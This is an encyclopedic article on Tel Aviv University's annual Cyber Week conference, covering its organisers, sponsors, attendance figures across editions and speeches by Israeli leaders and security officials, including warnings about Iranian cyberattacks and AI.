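# Cyber Week, Tel Aviv University's annual cybersecurity conference

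## What is Cyber Week, and who runs it?

Cyber Week is an annual international cybersecurity conference at Tel Aviv University. It grew out of a one-day conference in 2011 and now lasts four days and includes several dozen events. Two research centres at the university run it together with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the Israel National Cyber Directorate, the government's civilian cyber defence agency. The chairman, Isaac Ben-Israel, is a retired major general who heads both centres. His advice led the government to set up its first national cyber office.

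The organisers aim at an audience of security experts, executives, startups, investors, academics, diplomats and government officials, according to Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week* page. The conference usually takes place in late June, but the war with Iran pushed the 2025 edition back to December, as the news agency JNS reported in *CyberWeek 2025 highlights Israel’s role in global cybersecurity* (2025). The 2026 edition, which the organisers had first announced for June, took place on 9–12 November.

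### What happens in the week

The largest event is the Annual International Cybersecurity Conference, whose main sessions the organisers call the main plenary. It meets in Tel Aviv University's Smolarz Auditorium, and the university's *Main Plenary* page gives a limit of 1,200 seats. In 2023 it ran for two days. According to the university's 2023 programme, the first morning began with greetings from the university's president and the mayor of Tel Aviv and the presentation of a "Cyber Defender Award". Eight senior officials then spoke over 95 minutes, including the head of the National Cyber Directorate and the director of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service. Company speakers followed, including some from Google Cloud and the Israeli security firm CyberArk, and in the afternoon the French and Israeli privacy regulators discussed rules for AI.

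Smaller conferences accompany the plenary, most of them on a single industry or threat. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week & AI Week 2025* (2025), a brochure for the following editions, lists 49 events in 2023: 29 conferences, 13 roundtables, six social events and a workshop. That year's healthcare summit, for example, lasted one morning. Two Directorate officials opened it, the chief executive of a Tel Aviv hospital spoke about hospitals as targets, and a computer scientist from Johns Hopkins University described a hospital as an attacker would see it. Security chiefs from Israeli health providers and the Cleveland Clinic then discussed their concerns on a panel. Other conferences that year covered transport, ransomware, fraud and the defence of space systems. The December 2025 edition had about 35 events, according to Tel Aviv University's *Two weeks of Life-Changing, Life-Saving Tech* (2025),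 with full-day tracks on disinformation and quantum research and two more on online fraud, identity and finance.

The roundtables are smaller, and some are bilateral. In 2023, one was for Singapore and Israel and another was for Taiwan and Israel. That year's programme also included a startup exhibition, a youth conference and a short course on finding flaws in software.

The organisers also advertise competitions, and the week includes a hacker conference, BSidesTLV, which has its own website and sponsors. BSidesTLV calls itself a grassroots conference and draws security researchers, engineers and "red teamers", who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to test them. It also draws players of capture-the-flag contests, who break into purpose-built systems to find hidden pieces of text. BSidesTLV warns sponsors that this audience is "deeply allergic to marketing fluff". The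 venue is again the Smolarz Auditorium, with room for up to 1,200 people, according to BSidesTLV's *Sponsors* (2025) page.

In recent years the university has held AI Week, a conference on artificial intelligence that dates from 2019, alongside Cyber Week. The plan for June 2025 put an "Innovation Summit" for investors and researchers on Monday, the Cyber Week plenary on Tuesday, the AI Week plenary in the same hall on Wednesday, and BSidesTLV and a quantum technology day on Thursday. In 2026 the university scheduled AI Week for 9–11 November, the first three days of Cyber Week. AI Week's hosts differ slightly from Cyber Week's and include the university's Center for AI and Data Science. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds research and development, collaborates on AI Week.

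### Who may attend, and at what price

Attendance is free, although Tel Aviv University warned that workshops and training courses might carry a fee in 2022. Visitors register online for each event they want to attend, according to the university's FAQ, and every event is in English, without translation. The conference was also free in 2012, when it lasted a single day, since the invitation in the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *The Annual Cyber Security International Conference Proceedings 2012-2013* (2014) required only registration.

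Some events are closed to the public. In 2025 these included several sessions for policymakers and executives, and Tel Aviv University's *The CISO Experience* (2025) describes a separate, "exclusive" programme for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security.

Organisations pay to hold their own events during Cyber Week. The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center's *CyberWeek 2022 save the date* flyer describes the week as free but invites anyone who would like to co-host a bilateral roundtable to discuss pricing. Tel Aviv University makes a similar offer to foreign delegations, along with help in meeting sponsors and speakers. Neither offer lists a price.

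### The organisers

The older of the two university centres is the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security. Ben-Israel founded it in 2002 with the university's school of government and its security studies programme. It publishes research and policy reports on subjects from missiles and space to nuclear energy, and holds regular conferences with army officers, politicians and company executives. Ben-Israel told the audience at the June 2012 cyber conference that the Workshop had held more than 70 of these. The annual cyber conference began as one of them, and the Workshop supplied its format, its contacts and, at first, its name. The 2012 event was called the Workshop's second annual conference on cyber security.

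In 2013 the National Cyber Bureau, a policy office in the Prime Minister's Office, joined the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop in the conference's title, which became "Yuval Ne'eman Workshop and the National Cyber Bureau's 3rd Annual International Cyber Security Conference". In April 2014 the Bureau and the university founded the second centre, the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center. Tel Aviv University (2014) announced the launch at the fourth annual conference that September, with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu present. The centre is named after the businessman Len Blavatnik and was the first project in a $20 million programme of gifts that his family foundation had announced. The Bureau promised "major funding" over five years. The centre brings together about 50 faculty members and 200 researchers from computer science, law, engineering, the social sciences and other fields, and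 has a government-supported research fund.

Today the Blavatnik Center does most of the practical work of organising Cyber Week. In December 2025 the university described it as running Cyber Week, AI Week and a third conference, on defence technology, and enquiries about sponsorship, visas and delegations go to its address. The two centres are closely tied, though, since in 2023 they shared a head, Ben-Israel, and an executive director, Gili Drob-Heistein.

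The National Cyber Directorate has replaced the Bureau as co-host. It reports to the prime minister and is responsible for protecting civilian computer networks. It is also responsible for Israel's international standing in cybersecurity, which helps explain why a defence agency would co-host a conference. Its head speaks at the main plenary, its officials take part in side events such as the healthcare summit, and it supports the Center's research fund.

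The Foreign Ministry's role is less clear. The university's standing description of Cyber Week names the ministry as a joint host, while the December 2025 account lists it only as a collaborator, alongside the city of Tel Aviv, the government's Foreign Trade Administration and the Israel Export Institute. Its most visible contribution is bringing in visitors. In November 2026, the ministry and the Foreign Trade Administration arranged visits by 15 delegations, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *На Неделю кибербезопасности и искусственного интеллекта в Израиль прибыли делегации* (2026). Two ministry officials sat on the steering committee that helped draw up the 2017 agenda.

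### Isaac Ben-Israel and the National Cyber Initiative

Ben-Israel was born in Tel Aviv in 1949 and studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Tel Aviv University, where he now teaches. He joined the air force in 1967 and remained in the military until 2002. According to the university's biography of him for the conference, he led the air force's operations research branch and the analysis division of its intelligence arm, then headed military research and development from 1991 to 1997. In January 1998 he became a major general and director of MAFAT, the Defense Ministry's directorate for weapons and technology research. He received the Israel Defence Award twice, first for a weapon delivery system for the F-4 fighter.

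After retiring, he became a professor, founded the Workshop and set up RAY-TOP, a consulting company for governments and industry. He sat in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, for the centrist Kadima party from June 2007 to February 2009, and chaired the Israel Space Agency from 2005 to 2022. He was Netanyahu's adviser on cyber matters from 2010 to 2012.

The National Cyber Initiative came out of that last role. In November 2010 Netanyahu ordered a task force to plan how to make Israel one of the world's five leading countries in the cyber field. (The university's 2017 biography of Ben-Israel dates his appointment to 2011, but its 2022 version gives 2010, which fits the fuller account of the Initiative.) As chairman of the National Council for Research and Development, Ben-Israel led the task force, whose members came from the main research, development and defence bodies. Subcommittees examined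 the economic, academic and security aspects, and staff of the Workshop coordinated the work.

Israel already had bodies that did parts of this work. The Tehila project had protected government offices' internet connections since 1997, and the National Information Security Authority regulated the computer systems of critical infrastructure under a 2002 government resolution. The task force's main recommendation was a new office at the centre of government to advise the prime minister and the cabinet on all cyber policy, civilian and military. The government approved this on 7 August 2011, and the National Cyber Bureau started work in January 2012. Its job was to recommend policy, coordinate the agencies, improve the protection of infrastructure and encourage industry and universities. Much of its early activity was funding. With the Ministry of Science, it set aside 32 million shekels for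 academic research and 16 million for scholarships over 2012–2014. With the chief scientist of the industry ministry, it set aside 80 million for companies over two years from 2013.

In 2014 Netanyahu asked Ben-Israel to lead a second task force. Its work led the government to decide in February 2015 to create a National Cyber Security Authority, which would defend civilian networks directly. By 2017 the Bureau and the Authority together made up the National Cyber Directorate. Ben-Israel therefore led the groups behind both halves of the agency that now co-hosts his conference and supports his research centre. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week* page for 2022 credits him with a "cyber revolution", the first in the world to take the subject out of the security services' control. The organisers are describing their own chairman, but the sequence of government decisions does support the narrower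 claim that he shaped Israel's cyber institutions.

### Who pays

Visitors attend for free, so the week relies on its sponsors and hosts. In 2012 and 2013, the defence establishment was prominent among the backers, who were listed under "sponsored by" and "in association with". Those named in the appendix to the proceedings include MAFAT, which Ben-Israel had directed ten years earlier, the state-owned arms maker Rafael and a company called Altal Security. In the 2012 programme, a Rafael information security manager gave a talk, and Altal's chairman, who taught at the university's business school, chaired a session.

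Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2025 Conference Report & Highlights* lists six sponsorship tiers, from diamond to bronze, and a separate "distinguished partner". According to JNS, the sponsors that year included Google, Microsoft and the law firm Shibolet, with support from CyberArk and Check Point. The university's *Sponsors & Partners* page for 2022 has the same six tiers, with a "distinguished benefactor" above them, and shows what kind of sponsor takes each one.

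| Tier in 2022 | Number | Sponsors (examples below platinum) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished benefactor | 1 | The Sagol Network |
| Diamond | 1 | Forescout |
| Esteemed platinum | 4 | Check Point, Israel Aerospace Industries, Trellix, YL |
| Platinum | 6 | Bayer, Holisticyber, IBM, Microsoft, Sygnia, Team8 |
| Gold | 9 | CrowdStrike, CyberArk, Mandiant |
| Silver | 11 | Fortinet, Google, Nvidia |
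| Bronze | 10 | Acronis, Amdocs, Deutsche Telekom |

Most of these 42 sponsors were security or technology companies, but the arms industry was also represented, with Israel Aerospace Industries in the tier just below diamond. The Ministry of Defense was one of about forty "partners", which also included other ministries, embassies and trade associations.

The amounts the conference receives from its funders are not public. The 2025 report refers interested companies to the Blavatnik Center for "early bird sponsorship prices". Neither the lists of sponsors nor the announcements of government and Blavatnik money show how much goes to the conference itself.

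Sponsors also have links to the programme. On its *Cyber Week* page for 2017, Tel Aviv University thanks a 13-person steering committee for help with the agenda. Eight members worked at a total of seven companies, six of which (Microsoft, Check Point, Team8, EMC, Intel and IBM) were on that year's combined list of sponsors and partners. Ten of the 2022 sponsors had speakers in the main plenary of 2023. Firms of that size would be likely speakers at any security conference, so this is weak evidence that sponsorship buys a place on stage, but plenary audiences can expect to hear a good deal from companies that help pay for the event.

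### Cybertech and DefenseTech Week

Two other events in Tel Aviv are easy to confuse with Cyber Week. Cybertech is a separate conference and trade exhibition at the Expo Tel Aviv grounds, most recently held on 26–28 January 2026. A standard full pass cost $650 to $850, but the exhibition was free, as was entry for government and defence officials. The Foreign Ministry supports Cybertech too, as does the Economy Ministry, according to the conference's *3-Day Agenda* (2026). DefenseTech Week is more closely connected to Cyber Week, because the Workshop and the Blavatnik Center organise it on the same campus, with the Defense Ministry and MAFAT. It covers weapons and military technology, and was held for the second time on 2–3 December 2026. *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts* (Peli, 2026), an article critical of the university's defence ties, lists sessions on drones, robotic combat vehicles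 and AI in warfare, with Ben-Israel among the speakers.

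## How did it grow, and how large is it?

The conference lasted one day in 2011 and had grown into a five-day programme by 2017. The organisers counted 11,000 attendees in 2023. Attendance fell by half in 2024, during the Gaza war, and to 4,500 in 2025, but the organisers' publicity still gives the 2023 figure.

### From one day to a week

The first conference, on cyberwarfare, took place on 9 June 2011. The Workshop organised it with the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu: Israel should be a global cyber-power*. Netanyahu spoke at it, a month after announcing a national cyber project, according to Globes' *Netanyahu: "Israel could be a global cyber power"* (2011). The Workshop's proceedings also give 2011 as the starting year, and the 2012 conference was the second, although Tel Aviv University's page for the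 2024 edition dates Cyber Week from 2010.

The second conference lasted one day, 6 June 2012, and had 22 speakers, not counting greetings and session chairs. In 2013 the programme spread over several days. diplomacy.co.il's *3rd Annual International Cyber Security Conference of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop* (2013) gives the dates as both 9–12 June and 9–13 June. The programme opened with an invitation-only meeting of startups and investors, part of the annual meeting of the university's Board of Governors. The conference proper followed on 12 June. The announcement lists no events on the two days in between, so this was still a one-day conference with one extra event. The organisers expected 1,500 guests on the main day, 300 more than the Smolarz Auditorium's present limit.

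The main conference grew to two full days in 2014. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Innovation*, the programme for 14–15 September, gives the first day to startups, research and new technology, and the second to national strategy, the defence industry and threats to banks. Its title is still "The 4th Annual International Cybersecurity Conference", though the name Cyber Week was in use by then. In 2015 the university used both names for an event that ran from 22 to 25 June. Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2015* (2015) mentions "thousands of delegates from 45 countries" in the Smolarz Auditorium, although the auditorium could not have seated that many people at once.

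By 2017 the programme had its present form, with many smaller events around the plenary. Digital Watch's *Cyber Week 2017* lists more than 45 events over five days. By then the National Cyber Directorate and the Foreign Ministry had joined the two university centres as hosts. For 2018, Digital Watch lists more than 50 events and participants from over 60 countries. Both listings appeared before the conference took place, so their figures describe what was planned.

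The Media Line's *Israel's Annual Cyber Week Event Attracts Thousands* reports more than 8,000 attendees from some 80 countries, but gives no year. Its photograph shows Netanyahu speaking as prime minister, so the edition was probably before 2021, when Naftali Bennett held the office. The number of countries suggests 2018 or 2019.

### The pandemic and the 2023 peak

The organisers counted an edition in 2020, because 2015 was the fifth and 2021 the eleventh. Their list of past conferences goes back only to 2021, however, and it is unclear whether the 2020 edition met in person, moved online, or was not held but still counted.

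Cyber Week 2021 was a hybrid event, with 2,500 people attending in person and 3,700 online, from more than 80 countries, according to *What to Do When Everything is Vulnerable and Under Attack* (2021), an article from AFTAU, the university's Australian supporters' association. About 60% of the audience therefore attended online.

In its publicity for the 2023 edition, Tel Aviv University cited "more than 9,000 attendees from more than 80 countries" without giving the year, which was most likely 2022. The university's conference report for 2023 lists 400 speakers and 11,000 in-person attendees from 99 countries. Of those attending, 38% were there for the first time.

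### Editions in wartime

The 2024 edition took place as planned on 24–27 June, more than eight months into the Gaza war, but it was much smaller than the 2023 edition. Tel Aviv University's report for 2024 lists 5,300 in-person attendees, 300 speakers and 30 events, down from 49 events in 2023. First-time visitors accounted for most of the drop in attendance. Their number fell from about 4,200 to about 850, or 16% of the total, while the number of returning visitors fell from about 6,800 to 4,450.

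The organisers planned the next edition for 23–26 June 2025 but held it on 8–11 December. JNS attributes the delay to the 12-day war with Iran, which began on 13 June. The notices of the change give no reason. *Cyber Week & AI Week 2025*, a partner organisation's event page, says in Hebrew that the event is postponed to "the autumn months" and that details will follow. Israel Trade's *Israel Cyber and AI Week 2025* (2025), a page from Israel's trade office in Australia, gives the new dates.

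Conditions at the university that month fit the explanation from JNS. On 17 June Tel Aviv University (2025) told students that rocket fire had "profoundly disrupted daily life" and cut the academic year by a week. The year would now end on 25 June, the third of the four days planned for Cyber Week. However, a search engine's copy of Tel Aviv University's *TechFusion 2025* (2025), apparently stored on 11 June, already showed the December dates. This is weak evidence that the decision came before the war, because such date stamps are often wrong.

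The 2026 edition also moved, from 22–25 June to 9–12 November. On 29 December 2025, Israel Trade's *Israel Cyber Week and AI Week 2026* (2025) was still advertising an official delegation for the June dates. The organisers later changed the dates on their page without explanation. War is again a plausible cause, since Tel Aviv University's *Operation "Roaring Lion"*, a March 2026 notice to students, postponed all campus exams during an Israeli military operation. The notice does not mention Cyber Week, though, and the organisers have not publicly linked the move to the operation.

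### The editions compared

The table leaves out 2016, 2019 and 2020. A dash marks information that the sources named do not give.

| Year | Dates | Organisers | Reported attendance | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9 June | Workshop, INSS | – | – | The Jerusalem Post, Globes |
| 2012 | 6 June | Workshop | – | – | Yuval Ne'eman Workshop |
| 2013 | 9–12 or 9–13 June | Workshop, National Cyber Bureau | 1,500 expected on main day | – | diplomacy.co.il |
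| 2014 | 14–15 September | Workshop, Bureau, Blavatnik Center | – | – | Tel Aviv University |
| 2015 | 22–25 June | As in 2014, with the Prime Minister's Office | "Thousands" | 45 | Tel Aviv University |
| 2017 | 25–29 June | Workshop, Blavatnik Center, National Cyber Directorate, Foreign Ministry | – | – | Digital Watch |
| 2018 | 17–21 June | As in 2017 | – | Over 60 expected | Digital Watch |
| 2021 | – | As in 2017 | 2,500 in person, 3,700 online | Over 80 | AFTAU |
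| 2022 | – | – | Over 9,000 (probable year) | Over 80 | Tel Aviv University |
| 2023 | 26–29 June | As in 2017 | 11,000 in person | 99 | Tel Aviv University |
| 2024 | 24–27 June | As in 2017 | 5,300 in person | Over 76 | Tel Aviv University |
| 2025 | 8–11 December | Workshop, Blavatnik Center, Directorate; Foreign Ministry as collaborator | 4,500 | – | Tel Aviv University |
| 2026 | 9–12 November | As in 2017 | – | – | Tel Aviv University |

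The organisers' press release for 2023, which PR Newswire (2023) carried, adds the Economy Ministry to that year's hosts.

### The figure of 11,000

The best-known attendance figure for Cyber Week, 11,000, comes from the 2023 edition. On their page for the 2024 edition, the organisers wrote that "In 2023, Cyber Week brought together 11,000 attendees from over 99 countries". On their page for the November 2026 edition, they give slightly higher figures, "more than 11,000 attendees from over 100 countries", without saying which year these describe. The trade site Help Net Security lists the 2026 edition as an event that "attracts more than 11,000 attendees".

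JNS reported 11,000 attendees from 99 countries for December 2025, but this is almost certainly the 2023 figure repeated. The organisers reported 4,500 participants for 2025, and Tel Aviv University gives only 8,500 for Cyber Week, AI Week and DefenseTech Week combined.

There is no total attendance figure for 2026 to compare with the publicity. NEWSru.co.il reported on the third day that about 150 representatives of foreign companies, investment funds and government bodies had come for Cyber Week and the AI events. This number probably covers only the official guests, not everyone who came from abroad, because the article is mainly about delegations that ministries had arranged and its photographs came from the Economy Ministry's press office.

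### What the counts include

There are also two attendance figures for 2024. The conference report gives 5,300, while Tel Aviv University's *Cyber Week 2024* (2024), an article from the week after, gives 7,000. The article's figure covers "the combined annual events", which include AI Week. Tel Aviv University's *AI Week Conference Report* gives 1,700 attendees for the AI conference, which accounts for the entire difference. This suggests that the university counted people twice if they went to both conferences.

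The 2025 figure of 4,500 appears to exclude AI Week. DefenseTech Week had about 2,000 attendees, so if the three conferences drew 8,500 in total, AI Week had about 2,000 as well. On that basis, Cyber Week's attendance fell 15% between 2024 and 2025, from 5,300 to 4,500. Comparing 7,000 with 4,500 would suggest a 36% fall, mostly because the AI conference is missing from the second figure.

It is harder to know how many different people the totals represent, because none of the conference reports explains how the organisers counted. Registration is free and separate for each event, so a count of registrations would include people who never came and would count others several times. In 2023, an average of 225 registrations for each of the 49 events would have been enough to reach 11,000. For 11,000 different people to have come, the campus would have needed to receive an average of at least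 2,750 people a day, which is possible at a large university but is a much stronger claim than 11,000 registrations.

The youth conference drew 600 young people in 2024, and it is unclear from that year's report whether the total of 5,300 "in-person attendees" includes them. The 2025 total of 4,500 is for "participants" instead. The university offered a live stream that year, so this total may include some people who watched online.

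Even so, attendance does seem to have fallen after 2023. AI Week shrank by a similar proportion, from 4,000 attendees in 2023 to 1,700 in 2024, according to the organisers' brochure for the following editions. The number of Cyber Week events also fell, and events are easier to count than visitors. The programme has since recovered more than attendance has. The 2025 edition had about 35 events and 422 speakers, which was more speakers than in 2023 and roughly one for every 11 participants.

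### How many come from abroad

The foreign share of attendance has moved very differently from total attendance. The organisers reported it as 23% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Multiplying these shares by each year's attendance gives the following approximate numbers of foreign attendees.

| Year | Total | From abroad | From Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,000 | 2,530 | 8,470 |
| 2024 | 5,300 | 400 | 4,900 |
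| 2025 | 4,500 | 1,485 | 3,015 |

By these figures, foreign attendance more than tripled in 2025 but was still about 40% below its 2023 level. The Israeli audience shrank by almost 40% in 2025.

The university's article on 2024 gives a higher foreign share, 12%, or about 840 of the 7,000 people who attended the two conferences combined. Both percentages can be right if 400 of the 840 came to Cyber Week and the other 440 or so went to AI Week, where they would have made up 26% of the audience. That is plausible, since AI Week's foreign share was 25% in 2023, but it would mean that the war kept foreigners away from Cyber Week and hardly changed their share at AI Week, which was held on the same campus in the same week. Foreign attendance rose in 2025 even compared with the figure of 840.

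If the 2025 count of participants includes online viewers, who can follow from any country, they could account for part of the increase from 7.5% to 33%.

### Which sectors they come from

The largest group of visitors comes from high-tech companies, and almost a third come from government and the military combined. The 2025 column below matches shares to sectors in the order Tel Aviv University's report lists them. The results closely resemble the 2024 figures, which supports this matching.

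| Sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High tech | 32% | 38% |
| Government | 18% | 18% |
| Investment | 17% | 14% |
| Military (2024: military and security) | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | 9% | 12% |
| Academia | 7% | 6% |
| Other | 2% | – |

In 2025 about 810 participants came from government and 540 from the military. About 270 were academics, which is few for a conference hosted by a university. Startups, which the organisers count separately from these sectors, made up 23% of participants in 2025 and 24% in 2024.

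The 2023 report uses different categories, with separate entries for IT (19%) and security (16%) and none for investment, so most of its shares cannot be compared directly with those for 2024. Government and policy accounted for 12% of the audience in 2023 and the military for 3%. The government share was 50% larger in 2024, but the number of officials fell from about 1,320 to 950 because the total audience shrank.

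Developers and research staff were the largest group by job title in 2025, at 21%. Chief information security officers and other technology chiefs made up 15%, investors 8% and journalists 4%.

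## What do Israel's leaders, security agencies and companies use it for?

Officials and military personnel make up almost a third of the Cyber Week audience and include many of its best-known speakers. Prime Minister Netanyahu used the main plenary to announce national goals and attract investors. Agency heads have used it to explain new institutions and to accuse foreign states of attacks. Companies present their work to an audience that includes possible customers.

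### Netanyahu's "top five"

Netanyahu set the aim of making Israel one of the world's five leading cyber countries in his orders to the 2010 task force. Globes reported that he repeated it publicly at the first conference, in June 2011, saying that Israel had "the potential and the sparks of genius" to get there. The Jerusalem Post's report of the speech doesn't mention the number five, but has Netanyahu saying that Israel must "become a world cyberpower" and was already walking rather than crawling.

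The 2011 speech also helped make policy. Eviatar Matania, the first head of the National Cyber Bureau, later said that Netanyahu adopted the task force's recommendations at that conference, two months before the government approved them.

Netanyahu returned to the goal in later years, but the target rank changed. In 2012 he spoke only of joining the "leading superpowers in cyber", although his science minister, Daniel Hershkowitz, had just told the same audience that the target was the top five. According to Tel Aviv University, Netanyahu said in 2014 that Israel ranked among the top five. A year later he said, "We said we'd be among the top three. We are", according to the government's transcript, *PM Netanyahu addresses 5th International Cybersecurity Conference* (2015). In June 2017 he again gave the target as the top five and said that "by all accounts, we're there", according to *PM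 Netanyahu addresses TAU Cyber-Tech conference* (2017). NoCamels (2017) reported that he had made the same claim earlier that year at Cybertech, the rival conference. The official excerpt from his 2018 speech does not include a ranking.

The claim is hard to test because Netanyahu did not name a ranking or measure in any of these published remarks. In 2017, the closest he came to evidence was an estimate that Israel had received about 20% of the world's private cybersecurity investment the year before. He also estimated that Israel had 600 to 700 startups, but admitted that he had not counted. These figures show a successful industry, but are weak evidence of how well the country can defend its own networks.

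The other purpose of these speeches was to attract business. In 2015 Netanyahu promised tax breaks for companies that moved to Beersheba, the southern city where the government was placing its cyber headquarters, and told foreign guests, "if you're not in Israel, you should be". In 2017 he called cybersecurity a "great business" because no solution is permanent.

Netanyahu's 2018 speech began with a staged attack, in which a message on the screen announced that hackers from "a country not far from Israel" had taken over the conference and frozen the bank accounts of everyone in the hall. He then said that states could do much worse, and that the companies in the audience would not exist without the threat. He ended with "We want your business", according to *PM Netanyahu addresses cybersecurity conference at Tel Aviv University* (2018). The Algemeiner's *Israel's Netanyahu Warns of Cyber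 Risks That Can Down Fighter Jets* (2018) led with his warning that attacks could bring down military and civilian aircraft.

### New institutions

The National Cyber Bureau was five months old when Matania spoke at the June 2012 conference. He announced that Netanyahu had approved its budget and work plan, according to diplomacy.co.il (2012). In his speech, published in the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's proceedings, he said the Bureau would write a national defence concept and new regulations, set standards for the security market, and raise public awareness. It had begun a pilot with the energy and water ministry to map utilities and assess their risks, starting with one water company. It also planned a national "situation room" where civilian and defence agencies would share intelligence, so that an attack on one organisation could serve as a warning to others.

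Matania mentioned 50 million shekels for research and scholarships, and the Bureau and the science ministry later set aside close to that amount. He also said that measures to help industry would be ready in 2013, and funding for companies began that year. His model was Yozma, a government programme from 1993 that he credited with creating Israel's venture capital market from an initial $100 million.

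The university also used the 2014 conference to launch the Blavatnik Center. Netanyahu called the centre important for the country, and a representative of the donor, Len Blavatnik, accepted a certificate. The defence minister, the economy minister and former president Shimon Peres took part in the conference.

In 2015 Netanyahu presented two recent government decisions, to create the civilian National Cyber Security Authority and to create cyber forces in the army. He said it was difficult to decide where to "draw the fence". A company, an airbase and a power plant each need their own protection, but someone must also decide whom to tell when an attacker gets through. In 2017 he described the secure network that the government had built in response, which it used to exchange warnings and guidance with about 100 large companies and other organisations.

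### Warnings about foreign attackers

Yuval Diskin, until recently the head of the Shin Bet, told the 2011 conference that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had set up a "virtual army" against his online opponents. He also discussed claims that China could route all internet traffic through its own servers, but he was repeating foreign press reports, not disclosing Israeli intelligence.

Defence Minister Ehud Barak's speech in 2012 was more analytical. He compared the arrival of cyber weapons to that of the tank and the aeroplane, and gave three reasons why they are difficult to deal with:

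- A victim may not know whether a failure is an attack, or who is behind it, which weakens deterrence.
- Attacks continue in peacetime, so the line between war and peace is blurred.
- The army depends on civilian power, transport and communications, so the weakest of these systems limits its defence.

Barak wanted defenders to watch networks continuously for anomalies instead of responding to one incident at a time. He named no attacker.

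In a 2015 speech, Netanyahu said that Iran had been attacking Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States. He gave no examples, but ten days earlier the Israeli security company ClearSky had reported an Iranian campaign against 40 targets in Israel and 500 elsewhere, according to Israel National News.

The warnings became more specific under Yossi Karadi, a reserve brigadier general who has headed the National Cyber Directorate since May 2025. That December he said at Cyber Week that future wars might begin and end in cyberspace, and described a "digital siege" in which an enemy cuts off power and communications and contaminates the water supply. Ynetnews' *'One click can bring down a country'* describes recent incidents he disclosed there. He said an Iranian team was behind an attempted attack on Shamir Medical Center on Yom Kippur that had looked like the work of Qilin, a criminal ransomware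 group. During the June war, hackers had broken into security cameras at the Weizmann Institute of Science to film the impact of a missile fired at it. Staff there also received threatening emails containing their leaked personal information.

Karadi said the Directorate had counted 1,200 influence campaigns during the war. He also said Israel received 3.5% of the world's cyberattacks, making it the third most targeted country. That last figure came from Microsoft, a sponsor of the conference. The Directorate is the only source for the other claims. Agencies often withhold their evidence when they attribute an attack, because publishing it can reveal how they obtained it.

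### Karadi's speech of 10 November 2026

Karadi's main claim at the 2026 conference was that Iran is seeking to use AI for cyberattacks. In the fullest account, a Hebrew report by the Israeli news outlet Arutz Sheva, Karadi said that while the world tries to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, "we know" that Iran is also working on an AI-based offensive cyber capability that could harm other countries.

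The press accounts of the speech contain no evidence beyond Karadi's words "we know". They do not report him naming an attack, a group of hackers or an AI model. They also differ on what Iran is doing. In Arutz Sheva's version it is working to "develop" the capability, while ynet quotes him as saying that it is trying to "obtain" AI capabilities. Obtaining them could mean only getting access to existing models, whereas developing them suggests a larger programme. Evidence also matters because of the timing. The Yeshiva World's *CYBER WARNING* noted that the speech came when it was uncertain whether the United States and Israel would soon strike Iran.

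His second argument, that AI favours the attacker, does not depend on secret information. An attacker needs only one model and one target, and can choose when to act. Defenders must protect many organisations around the clock against attacks from many models, while complying with regulations. According to ynet, Karadi said this advantage would last only until Israel had built AI into its national defences. But the imbalance is older than AI. Barak told the 2012 conference that a single capable hacker could do huge damage to a national system.

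Karadi then argued that the main danger is attrition. An enemy can wear a country down with many smaller attacks, he said, instead of winning with one large one. A state that recovers more slowly than its enemies attack will therefore weaken gradually. This was a change of emphasis from the "digital siege" of eleven months earlier, in which the country collapses all at once.

It also differs from what he said twelve days later in an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI*. He called damage to critical infrastructure "the biggest threat" and said no cyberattack had significantly affected life in Israel in three years, despite thousands of attempts. The two views are compatible if he was forecasting attrition, but his account gives little sign that attrition has begun to work. The number of incidents fits the argument better. In January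 2026 Karadi had told Cybertech that the Directorate handled more than 26,000 serious incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some of that increase could come from better detection or reporting.

Karadi ended the speech by bringing a humanoid robot called Roberta on stage. It came from the laboratory of Yuval Elovici, a computer security professor who had spoken at the 2012 conference. Karadi asked the audience to imagine a million robots from one manufacturer working in dozens of countries, and a software update or cyberattack that makes them all perform the same dangerous action at once, hurting people.

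The scenario is hypothetical, but many machines can indeed share one point of failure. In the later interview, Karadi discussed recent attacks on supermarket refrigerators in Europe and explained that attackers can reach the controllers of such equipment when they are exposed to the internet. He said attackers had tried to reach similar controllers in Israel during the current war. Those attacks are much smaller in scale than the hijacking of a million robots, but they show how an intruder can move from attacking data to attacking physical equipment.

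### Companies on stage

Companies have played a large part in the programme from early on. Of the 22 speakers in 2012, 13 came from business, counting those from a bank and the state-owned arms makers Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries. Five were ministers or officials, three were academics and one was a writer. The foreign companies included IBM, the American arms maker Lockheed Martin and the security firm RSA. A panel in 2013 had speakers from the Israeli arms maker Elbit Systems, the electronic warfare manufacturer Elta and the security firms Radware and CyberArk.

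Some speakers used their talks partly to advertise. In 2012, Doron Rotem of Israel Aerospace Industries explained how an enemy could sabotage a missile interceptor through its supply chain. A tampered component might fail only on a certain trajectory and at a certain altitude, so ordinary tests would miss it. He then described his division's training and detection systems and said it supplied them to other organisations. Robert Shaw, the head of the American company Net Optics, said in his talk that the firm would soon announce a research centre in Israel.

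The Russian antivirus entrepreneur Eugene Kaspersky gave the most critical company talk that year. His firm had just announced its discovery of Flame, a spying program found mainly in Iran. Many observers suspected Israel of a role in Flame and in Stuxnet, an earlier program that had damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Kaspersky told the audience that his research on the two programs was "nothing personal", and asked their makers to be more accurate "next time", since Stuxnet had infected computers around the world.

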